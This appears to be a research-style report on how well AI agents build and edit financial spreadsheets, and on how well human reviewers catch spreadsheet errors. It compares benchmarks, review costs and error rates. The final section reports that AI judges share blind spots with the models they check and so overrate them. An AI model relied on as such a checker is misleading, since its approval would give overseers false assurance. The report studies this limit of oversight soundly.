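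That first version took its tasks from modelling competitions and a training course, and tested more than 18 agents. Agents using Claude Fable 5 did best, followed closely by those using GPT-5.6 Sol. Results fell sharply when a task needed more than a few linked calculations. MBABench-2.0 uses newly written tasks, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

Long formulas also make a model harder to review. On one hard task in the newer benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered every question correctly but used nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. Splitting such a formula into steps on separate rows gives the same result and lets a reviewer see which step went wrong.

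The product an AI model runs in affects this kind of quality more than it affects accuracy. Commercial products using the same AI model had similar numerical accuracy but quite different pass rates. The Excel add-ins often left out names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes explaining the formulas. The same AI models included these more often when they ran in the vendors' apps. Many finance staff use the add-ins, so they may get financial models that are just as accurate but take longer to check.

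### What bankers made of AI drafts

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker's work. The bankers who completed the tasks took five hours on average and up to 21. The agents had to find data in company filings and a market-data service, then produce the files a senior banker had asked for. Of the 100 tasks, 86 called for an Excel file, but many also required slides or a report, so the scores cover more than financial modelling.

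The study tested nine models: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5 and GLM 5. All are older than the models in MBABench-2.0. Bankers wrote a separate rubric for each task, with an average of 150 criteria, and an AI judge applied the rubrics.

Handshake AI, which ran the study, places experts with AI developers to help train and evaluate their models, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The company therefore stands to gain if developers conclude that their models need more expert training. But the researchers published the tasks and rubrics, so others can check the results.

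To find out what the scores meant in practice, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it stands | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

In 69% of the ratings, the banker would still have worked from the AI's output rather than start from scratch. These percentages are shares of ratings, not of the roughly 500 bankers who contributed to the project. But only 32% of ratings called for moderate edits or less, so in at least 37% the banker would have built on a draft that they thought needed major rework or worse. In 55% of the ratings, the banker thought that submitting the work unchanged had a more than 99% chance of a bad outcome.

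The ratings may even be generous. In a separate blind comparison of outputs, many bankers later admitted missing critical checks, such as whether the workbook's key values came from formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 in particular produced polished files in which most key values were typed in.

The study's best-known figure, that 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs were acceptable, is an estimate based on rubric scores. The researchers chose a cutoff of 80% because it best separated work that needed light edits at most from the rest. Outputs above the cutoff were 3.35 times as likely to get a good rating as those below it. In an average run, GPT-5.4 cleared the cutoff on 16% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 9%.

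An output rated "acceptable" can still have a serious fault. Only 2% of GPT-5.4's outputs met every criterion that the bankers had marked as critical, so roughly seven out of eight "acceptable" outputs must have failed at least one.

The researchers ran each task three times. GPT-5.4 passed all three runs on 13% of tasks and at least one run on 23%. If every task had the same 16% chance of success and the runs were independent, those figures would be about 0.4% and 41%. Success evidently depends much more on the task than on luck. A firm that gets a poor model from an agent will seldom get a good one by asking again, but it may learn which kinds of work the agent handles reliably.

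GPT-5.4's failures don't follow the pattern in MBABench-2.0. The researchers classified the first clear mistake in each failed run: 41% were faulty code or formulas, 27% reasoning errors, 18% abandoned searches for data and 13% invented figures. One task was to show how three ways of financing Datadog's proposed purchase of PagerDuty, a smaller rival software company, would affect earnings per share. The agent did the calculations in a Python script and wrote only the results into Excel, so changing the purchase price in the workbook would not have updated anything else. The workbook scored 22 out of 100. In another merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue.

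The contrast with the newer study comes partly from counting first mistakes instead of causes of wrong answers, and may partly reflect real progress, since the later GPT and Claude models make few building errors. Scores rose significantly when bankers added the background knowledge and formatting rules that a colleague would take for granted, and that result does carry over. Agents evidently don't know some of the conventions that bankers leave unstated, which is consistent with the large share of misjudgements in MBABench-2.0.

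### How 76% and 16% can both be right

AI models do much better on the Excel Modeling Benchmark from Vals AI than in the other studies. By 20 October 2026, when Vals AI archived the benchmark's first version, 14 of the 77 AI models listed had scored above 70%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 76.67%. The tasks are similar in scale to those in the other studies, since experts would need at least five hours to build each Excel model. Much of the gap comes from how the benchmark is scored.

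Vals AI sets each task in two forms. In one, the agent fills in a ready-made workbook skeleton, and the score is the share of cells that match the expert version. In the other, the agent builds the workbook from scratch and earns partial credit from a rubric. Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% with the skeleton and 72.6% from scratch. The headline figure is the average of the two, so it doesn't measure building from scratch alone.

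That second score combines three kinds of check. Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas and 81% on presentation, but only 64% on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong value. One early mistake in a long chain of calculations can therefore make most of the results wrong even though most of the formulas pass. Leveraged-buyout and discounted-cash-flow models have the longest chains, and Fable 5.1 scored 70% on each, compared with 87% on summaries of company data.

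| Benchmark | Agent | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBABench-2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | Average share of marks | 90.1% |
| MBABench-2.0 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Workbooks that pass | 16% |
| Vals AI | Claude Fable 5.1 | Average score | 76.67% |
| Vals AI | GPT-6 Astra | Average score | 71.70% |
| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Average share of marks | 58.1% |
| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Outputs with at least 80% of marks | 16% |
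| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Outputs that meet every critical criterion | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 71.70% on one benchmark but had a pass rate of 16% on another. Those benchmarks use different tasks, but there is a similar gap between average score and pass rate within MBABench-2.0, where the tasks are the same. Fable 5.1 earned 90.1% of the available marks there on average, yet no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

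This is because correct final answers carry only about 10% of the total weight, so a workbook with a wrong valuation and no other fault would score about 90%. An agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and formatting that the file already has. The pass rule, by contrast, requires every answer to be correct. On DayMonthYear, an agent with 129 of 130 answers right (99%) still fails. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would get all 130 right only 27% of the time.

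A firm can use an average score to compare products or judge how much of a draft it can keep. A pass rate is closer to the chance that a workbook is usable as delivered. Like the scores on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, neither measure separates material errors from trivial ones.

Despite the poor pass rate, even a draft that needs hours of repair could save time, because Fable 5.1 took only about half an hour and cost $15.93 per model on the Vals AI tasks. Whether it does depends on how quickly a person can find the draft's errors, which none of these benchmarks measured.

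## How well do people catch errors in spreadsheets, their own and an AI's?

A person checking a spreadsheet alone usually finds about 40% to 65% of its errors. Typing slips are easier to catch than faulty reasoning. Almost all of this evidence comes from spreadsheets that people built, and researchers know much less about how well people check spreadsheets that an AI has edited. The most closely related studies suggest that a plausible AI draft can make people less careful.

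### How often people get a cell wrong

People get most cells right when they build a spreadsheet. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large collections of industry code inspections, reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

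The more separately written formulas a result depends on, the more likely it is to be wrong. If each formula has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, a result that depends on 25 of them is right only 37% of the time. With 100 formulas, it is right 2% of the time.

People seldom know when they have made an error in a spreadsheet. *Spreadsheet Errors* describes an experiment in which students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that it contained a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When the researchers later asked the class who thought they were among the 14% without a mistake, well over half raised their hands.

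Experience seems to help less than one might expect. In another experiment from the same review, 24% of MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development made an error, compared with 35% of those with little or no experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, too few to rule out a real advantage. Working together made a clearer difference. On one task, four of 15 groups of three (27%) produced a faulty spreadsheet, compared with 86% of people working alone.

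### What auditors find in working models

A widely repeated claim is that 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors. This matches the total in Panko's 2016 review, which covers 85 spreadsheets that auditors, tax officials and others inspected closely, most for several days each. His earlier review found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The totals differ mainly because the later total excludes 273 spreadsheets from 1992. The auditor who checked those spreadsheets reported only errors large enough to require more tax, and found such errors in 11% of them.

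Other audits behind the 94% figure defined errors differently. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, while KPMG counted "major errors". Thirty of the 85 spreadsheets come from one study of financing models. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) points out that this study reported "issues" that auditors raised about first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30, the share of spreadsheets with errors is still 91%. But the average share of wrong cells, which an earlier version of Panko's table put at 5.2%, falls to 1.3%, and that average is based on only 13 spreadsheets.

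Powell and colleagues then audited 50 workbooks themselves. The workbooks came from consulting companies, a bank, an energy company, a state agency, other organisations and software companies' websites. The auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training. They ran two error-checking programs on each workbook, used the results to look for errors, and then read any formulas they had not yet reviewed. The audits covered 270,722 formulas.

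| What counts as an error | Workbooks with at least one | Share of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results and risky practices, such as typing a number into a formula | 94% | 1.79% |
| Wrong results only | 86% | 0.87% |

The table's second row covers 2,353 cells but only 281 separate mistakes, because one mistake is often repeated across a whole spreadsheet row. If each mistake counts once, as Panko and Halverson recommend, people made about one per 960 formulas. That rate makes people look more accurate than they are, because many of the formulas are themselves copies. Human and AI error rates are therefore comparable only if both count copied cells the same way.

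The workbooks also varied widely around the average. About two-thirds had wrong results in fewer than 2% of their formulas, while the worst had them in 17%.

These audits probably missed many errors. The auditors had no access to the developers, accepted any suspicious formula they could not be sure was wrong, and spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, argue that this was too little time, and that auditors who don't know what a workbook is for will overlook mistakes in its plan. Powell and colleagues agree that their own method almost certainly underestimates the error rate.

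In a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), the same team did talk to the developers. Two researchers separately audited each of 25 workbooks from five organisations. They raised 381 possible problems, and after discussion they and the developers confirmed 117 as errors. Most of the suspicious cells were therefore correct or merely poor practice, but a reviewer with only the file could not always have known this.

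Correcting 47 of the 117 confirmed errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Correcting most of the others changed the affected result by less than 10%, but four corrections changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error exceeded $100 million. Panko similarly says in his 2008 paper that significant errors are very widespread but "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

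The most important workbooks did not get the most care. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were among the most error-prone, while a medical practice's staff rota was among the best. A small consulting company had no errors in any of its five workbooks, so a high error rate is not inevitable. Developers elsewhere most often blamed time pressure for errors.

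### How many errors a reviewer finds

People are much worse at finding mistakes in spreadsheets than at avoiding them. According to Panko's 2016 review, the average detection rate in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants was 60%. In most of these experiments, researchers planted errors in a spreadsheet and counted how many of them the participants found.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found. A firm could probably get the same benefit by having three people review a model separately and combining their lists.

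If three reviewers each had an independent 63% chance of spotting each error, together they would find 95% of the errors. In practice, the three found fewer because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Adding a reviewer helps, but less than this calculation suggests.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) summarises a 1993 experiment in which participants found 56% of the errors on average. Professional experience made little difference. Qualified accountants found slightly more errors than MBA students, and experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

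Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally. Aurigemma and Panko tested this by having students review 44 spreadsheets that other students had built, containing 97 genuine errors. The reviewers found 56%, close to the result with planted errors. Two error-checking programs did far worse. Five students who already knew where the errors were recorded whether each program had usefully flagged each one, and it had in only five of 970 cases.

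The reviewers found 69% of the execution errors, where the person had the right idea but typed it incorrectly. They found only 48% of the planning errors, where the idea itself was wrong, for example because the person chose the wrong method. Planning errors made up 84% of the total.

For a thesis that Aurigemma and Panko report, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience. They found 37% of the errors on average, and nobody found all of them.

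| Planted error | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Formula uses the wrong range | 57% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Mistyped data | 32% |
| Sum includes values that it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% |

The silent error in the acquisition model is an interest formula that takes the loan balance from the wrong column. It most resembles the formula that adds the wrong cell. At a detection rate of 42%, a single reviewer would be more likely to miss it than to find it. A second AI assistant would not be a safe substitute for the reviewer, because such systems leave many planted errors unrepaired.

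Finance professionals may do better than these figures suggest. Powell, Baker and Lawson's *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008) notes that most laboratory participants had no training in finding errors, and warns against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to working spreadsheets. A reviewer who knows the firm's template and has the loan agreement at hand has advantages over those participants. But the experiments used small spreadsheets, and no participant had to check 12 linked sheets before a deadline.

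Thorough checking takes far longer than most people expect. Software teams limit a code inspection to about 100 to 200 lines an hour, because faster inspections find fewer errors. Aurigemma and Panko estimate, from one author's experience, that inspecting a commercial spreadsheet takes each member of a three-to-five-person team about 50 hours. Even a careful team inspection of software usually finds only 60% to 80% of the errors.

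### Two errors that people missed

Value at risk estimates the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days, such as the worst five in 100. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit on four days in a row. On 30 January it adopted a new model, and its reported risk immediately fell by about half, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later found faults in how it had set up the new model and went back to the old one.

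Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) says the bank's own report found that one formula error lowered the value at risk. The spreadsheet divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. For rates of 4% and 6%, it gave 2 divided by 10, or 20%, when the correct answer was 2 divided by 5, or 40%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, every result was half what it should have been, and none looked obviously wrong.

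The model also relied on staff copying and pasting data between a series of Excel files, according to the bank's report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The error made the trading positions look safer than they were, at a time when the office needed a lower number and had little incentive to question one. The positions lost the bank about $6 billion, and a correct spreadsheet would not have made them profitable.

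In September 2008, a spreadsheet error that involved no calculation added 179 unwanted contracts to the list of those Barclays might take over as it bought Lehman Brothers' American business out of bankruptcy. Someone had hidden the rows for these contracts instead of deleting them, so a reviewer who compared every visible value in the spreadsheet with its source would have found nothing wrong. The rows reappeared when a junior lawyer at the bank's law firm reformatted the file and converted it to a PDF for the court. The firm noticed only after the court had approved the sale, and had to ask the court to exclude the contracts.

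### What changes when an AI made the draft

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Someone may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to look for a problem because the system gave no warning. In the acquisition model, the analyst might approve the faulty interest formula because it looks professional, or skip the revenue sheet because the assistant's summary mentions only the debt schedule.

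People showed this bias with much simpler tools. Panko describes a 2005 experiment in which students wrote with or without a grammar checker. Those who had the checker made more grammatical errors, because they often accepted its incorrect suggestions.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment closer to financial work, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task required a recommendation based on interview notes and a spreadsheet of company data, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without AI. GPT-4 is long outdated, and newer systems would probably make fewer mistakes on this task. The result still matters because many consultants failed to reject a wrong answer even though they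 had the evidence to do so.

Those consultants were using AI to solve a problem rather than reviewing a finished file. In *BankerToolBench*, bankers who compared AI outputs later admitted that they had not checked whether key values came from formulas, and some of those files looked highly polished. Tedium may add to the problem. Panko's 2016 review includes engineering estimates that people make about twice as many errors under very low stress as under the best conditions. Reading hundreds of cells that are nearly all correct could have a similar effect, although the estimates come from other kinds of work.

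Much of the favourable evidence on AI in accounting concerns speed. In Choi and Xie's field study *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), accountants who used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers. The time saved could go to checking, but neither result measures how many of the AI's errors the accountants caught, so the study doesn't justify a lighter review.

### What finance staff believe

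In a survey by Macabacus, which sells Microsoft Office tools for finance teams, 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 46% of these respondents chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". So about 29% of all respondents suspected an error but could not point to one. Another 38% were confident that no such error had occurred.

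Randall's headline goes further than the survey, which asked individuals rather than firms and also covered errors that stayed inside the company. Macabacus (2026) says it drew on a survey of its 75,000 users, but neither its press release nor Randall's article gives the number who replied. Macabacus also sells AI-powered review tools, so it benefits if firms worry about unchecked output. Most finance teams have probably sent out human errors too, given how many working spreadsheets contain errors. The survey had no matching question about human mistakes, so it provides little evidence on whether AI has made matters worse.

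The answers about working habits are more useful. Among analysts and associates, who often produce the AI-assisted drafts, 43% said AI had raised their confidence in the work, compared with 29% of staff at vice president level and above. If only a junior analyst checks a file, the firm is relying on the group that trusts the output more.

In the same survey, 85% of respondents said they spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client. At the pace of a software inspection, a reviewer can check 50 to 100 separate formulas in half an hour. That might be enough for the acquisition edit, which involves 20 decisions, but not for a newly built 12-sheet model.

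### An AI that beat its human baseline

In one published comparison, *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026), AI outperformed people at "financial spreading", in which a lender's staff copy figures from a borrower's accounts and tax filings into a standard format. Staff must also match up different reporting periods, avoid counting the same interest expense twice, and split long-term debt into the part due soon and the rest. The test covered 1,312 fields in 84 documents based on real lending cases.

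| System | Fields that match the expected value |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% |
| Human baseline | about 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% |

An 89% match rate leaves about 144 wrong fields, while a 96.5% rate leaves about 46. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the human baseline, so whether AI outperforms people depends on which model a firm uses.

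The human figure should be treated with caution. Klees and Eber work for Taktile, which sells software for automating lending decisions, and they don't explain how they measured the baseline, including how many people did the task, how experienced they were, how long they had, or whether anyone had reviewed their work. A field counts as correct only if it follows the lender's rules precisely, and one common human error was applying ambiguous rules inconsistently. Some of the 11% may therefore reflect unclear rules more than careless work. The 96.5% may also be slightly too high because it is the best result from several set-ups on the same documents.

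People and AI tended to make different mistakes. People ignored notes in the accounts, applied guidelines inconsistently and made typing errors. When the strongest AI set-up made a mistake, it had usually found the right number but put it in the wrong field or applied the wrong convention to it, especially when classifying debt. A reviewer who only checks that the number appears in the source document will miss this kind of mistake. The reviewer also has to know the lender's rule for that type of debt.

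Spreading also differs from editing a model because each field has an expected value and the system does not have to preserve thousands of linked formulas around it. A lender can reasonably take the result as evidence that AI could produce a first draft for this task. The result does not show whether a reviewer would find the 46 remaining errors.

### Is it enough for an AI to match people?

A common argument for lighter review is that people make mistakes too, so an assistant only has to be as accurate as the analyst it replaces. Rough figures suggest that some assistants may already be that accurate. If an analyst had a 3.9% chance of getting each of the 20 decisions in the acquisition edit wrong, the whole edit would be right about 45% of the time. The *SpreadsheetBench 2* results suggested 34% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.6 on an edit of that size. The comparison is loose because the human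 error rate comes from laboratory participants and is measured per cell, not per decision, but it gives no reason to think an unreviewed human edit is safe.

The argument is a good objection to demanding that AI edits be error-free. A firm that accepts human edits after a given review has no reason to reject AI edits that contain as much error after the same review. But even if the AI's drafts are as accurate as a person's, more errors may remain after review because the reviewer may find fewer of the AI's.

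How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on the kind of error. In MBABench-2.0, misread instructions and poor judgement caused 72% of the wrong answers, and the stronger agents made few building errors. These failures resemble planning errors, which reviewers find hardest to catch. If a reviewer finds 69% of execution errors and 48% of planning errors, the overall detection rate is about 59% in a file with equal numbers of each. If a better assistant makes no execution errors, the file contains half as many errors, but the detection rate drops to 48%. Fewer errors then go undetected, but their number falls by less than half.

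Some AI errors also appear where an experienced reviewer would not think to look. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an agent that was asked to correct font colours in a valuation rewrote its formulas, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do. Reviewers learn which cells to check from their colleagues' habits, and those lessons may not apply to an assistant.

An assistant can also produce more work than the same people can check. If a team makes three times as many edits at the same error rate, reviewers have three times as many errors to find. Unless the firm adds reviewers, each edit gets a third of the time, and a hurried review finds fewer errors. Similar assistants may also make the same mistake. Seven agents in MBABench-2.0 gave the same wrong answer about cash from share capital, so a firm whose analysts all use similar assistants could have one misunderstanding in many financial models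 at once. Human analysts can share a mistaken belief too, but the errors of 20 analysts would probably vary more.

An analyst who reviews an assistant's edits may know the workbook less well than one who makes the edits by hand. Updating a debt schedule by hand requires the analyst to trace where the loan balance comes from and which sheets use the interest, which can expose an old error or an assumption that no longer holds. When the assistant does the tracing, the analyst sees mainly the result and has to set aside time to learn how the sheet works before checking it. Software inspection teams do this routinely because their method requires them to understand the code and its purpose before looking for errors.

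Analysts may catch some errors more easily in an assistant's work than in their own. People overlook their own mistakes partly because they already believe their reasoning is right, and an analyst has no such belief about a formula that an assistant chose. That may help with the interest formula, where the analyst knows when the loan begins and only has to look at the right cell. It will not help with the repayment dates if the analyst and the assistant have made the same mistake about the loan agreement.

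## How much error can be tolerated?

How much error a firm can tolerate depends on how many decisions the edit involves, how many errors the reviewers catch, and what an uncaught error would cost. An assistant that gets 99% of its decisions right still has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in the acquisition edit. That risk might be acceptable in a rough first estimate, but hardly in a model used to set the price.

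### How small error rates add up

Suppose an assistant gets each decision right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all k decisions right with probability p^k, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − p^k.

| Accuracy per decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

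The acquisition edit has 20 decisions, so the middle column applies. Most people would guess a lower chance of error than it shows. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error anywhere in the spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. With ten separately written formulas, the chance is already 40%.

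The formula also gives the accuracy needed to meet an error target. To keep the chance of any error in 20 decisions down to 1%, the assistant has to be 99.95% accurate on each decision. For 100 decisions, it has to be 99.99% accurate. A claim of "99% accuracy" therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor counted and how many of those items a typical edit contains.

### Why counting cells gives the wrong answer

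The formula overstates the chance of an error if k counts cells instead of decisions. The acquisition edit changes 240 cells, and at 99% accuracy per cell the formula gives a 91% chance of at least one error. But those cells come from only 20 decisions. If the assistant chooses the right row to link, all 12 cells that depend on that choice are normally right.

Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, therefore applies the calculation to unique formulas, counting each one once however often it is copied. One workbook she reviewed had 67,013 formula cells but only 351 unique formulas, and another had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas. If 1% of unique formulas are wrong, the smaller workbook is slightly more likely to contain an error (97% compared with 94%).

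Audits of working spreadsheets show the same clustering. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an average of 10.05 cells for each error or risky practice that auditors found. Errors in AI edits cluster too. If they were independent, an assistant that gets 90% of cells right would almost never complete a workbook with over 1,000 target cells, yet Claude Opus 4.6 completed about a third of the financial-modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

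Mistakes can also cluster in the same edit. Suppose the assistant misreads the loan agreement in one edit out of 20, gets four of that edit's 20 decisions wrong each time, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It is right on 99% of decisions, and 5% of its edits contain an error, compared with 18.2% if the mistakes were independent. At 99% accuracy, the share of faulty edits could be anywhere from 1%, if all 20 decisions always fail together, to 20%, if no edit has more than one mistake. A firm therefore has to count faulty edits directly to know their share.

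Links between cells spread a mistake further, as happened with the interest error in the acquisition model. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) applies the formula 1 − p^k to chains of linked cells, where k is the number of cells that feed a result. It also warns against using one error rate for every cell, because complex formulas contain errors more often than simple ones. With a single rate, a chain of five cells always looks safer than a chain of nine, even if the five contain much more complex formulas.

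### When a review pays for itself

Manufacturers faced a similar question when deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's manufacturing blog, describes a rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. The buyer should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one, then inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio and none if it is below.

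Reviewers of financial models miss errors, so the rule needs a detection rate. Let q be the chance that an edit contains a material error, L the average loss if nobody catches it, d the detection rate and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is q × L. With one, it is q × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The review saves money when

q × d × L > c.

The break-even value of q is therefore c ÷ (d × L). With a detection rate of 60%, a loss of $200,000 and a review cost of $400, it is 400 ÷ 120,000, or 0.33%. If q is 18.2%, the $400 review prevents an expected loss of nearly $22,000. Skipping the review would make financial sense only if the assistant got at least about 99.98% of its decisions right.

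These inputs are illustrative. The detection rate is roughly the average from laboratory experiments. The $400 pays for about three and a quarter hours of review at $123 an hour, and field auditors spent about that long on an average workbook. Checking only the edit could take less time. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls, describes an experiment in which students took about 45 minutes to inspect some 20 unique formulas, though they had no loan agreement to read.

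The loss estimate is little more than a guess. A buyer who relied on the faulty interest formula could overpay by $6 million. If one uncaught error in 30 cost that much and the others cost nothing, the average loss per uncaught error would be $200,000.

| Inputs | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| Loss $200,000, detection 60%, review $400 | 0.33% |
| Loss of $10,000 | 6.7% |
| Loss of $6 million | 0.011% |
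| Detection rate of 30% | 0.67% |
| Review cost of $4,000 | 3.3% |

A review pays in every row when q is 18.2%. That figure is based on the assumption that every error is material, but many are not. Of the 117 errors that Powell and colleagues found, some had no effect and another 24 changed a result by less than $10,000. Some developers already knew that a formula was not quite right and considered the result close enough. If only one error in ten is material, q for the acquisition edit falls to 2.0%. A review then still pays in the base case, but not when the loss is $10,000 or the review costs $4,000.

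The loss is the hardest input to estimate. Baudin notes that damage to a company's reputation is often the largest part of it, and that a defect does more harm the later someone finds it. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures and concluded that the size of the error rarely determined the severity of the harm, which depended more on what the organisation used the spreadsheet for.

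Two of their cases show that the harm from an error depends heavily on whether someone can undo the result. In 2003, a copying mistake misaligned the Canadian power company TransAlta's bids for electricity contracts. The bids were binding, so the company lost $24 million. In 2026, a shifted row in an Excel file caused Sutter County in California to receive $80 million too much in state education money. The county noticed and returned the excess. A mistake in the acquisition model likewise costs far less if it is caught before the buyer signs.

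Publicly reported failures are unusually severe, so they cannot be used to estimate the average loss, but they show that L can be very large even for a simple slip. Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because someone entered one date incorrectly, and the acquisition edit also begins with a date.

Because the break-even rule uses averages, it treats a 1% chance of losing $20 million the same as a certain loss of $200,000, but a small firm might survive only the smaller loss. In 2018 the British drinks group Conviviality, which was already fragile, made a £5.2 million arithmetic error in a spreadsheet. Thorne and Collins say the error contributed to its collapse. A fragile firm should review more than the rule suggests.

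Finding an error also doesn't help if the correction is wrong. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave 13 professionals a test containing a faulty reference to another sheet. Only 38% corrected the reference, while another 46% noticed the problem but entered another wrong formula. For the break-even rule, d should count only errors that are fixed correctly.

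### What remains after one review, or two

Review reduces the risk of error but does not eliminate it. If 18.2% of edits contain a material error and a reviewer catches 60% of them, 40% of 18.2%, or 7.3%, of edits still contain one. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce this to 2.9%, provided the two reviewers miss errors independently.

This calculation assumes that a faulty edit contains only one error. When there are two, the reviewer has to find both. Allowing for that raises the figures slightly, to 7.7% and 3.2%. The underestimate grows as errors become more common. At 95% accuracy per decision, the calculation gives a residual error of 26% after one review, but the correct figure is 33%.

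By the break-even rule, the second review is worth about $8,700 and costs $400. The rule would even justify five reviews in a row, because the edit would still have a 0.47% chance of containing an error when it reached the fifth reviewer. Few firms would do this, and rightly so, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58% of the planted errors on average. The researchers then pooled the corrections of every possible hypothetical group of three students. These groups corrected 81% of the errors on average and missed 19%, but they would have missed only about 7% if the students' misses had been independent.

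Suppose that 20% of the errors in the acquisition edit are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because neither has read the loan agreement, and that each reviewer finds 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% of all errors, but together they miss the invisible 20% and a sixteenth of the other 80%, which makes 25% in total. The residual error is then 4.6% instead of 2.9%.

Adding reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 3.6%, because they all miss the same errors. Someone who reads the loan agreement could find errors that any number of people checking only the workbook would miss. Two reviewers who work from different evidence are therefore more useful than two who repeat the same check.

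A second AI assistant may share even more blind spots with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 AI models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

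The overlap matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. In the acquisition model, a second assistant that also assumed the repayment dates stay fixed would approve the first assistant's schedule.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong. None of these experiments involved spreadsheets, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a firm has no good reason to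 count a second AI check as an independent review without testing whether it is independent.

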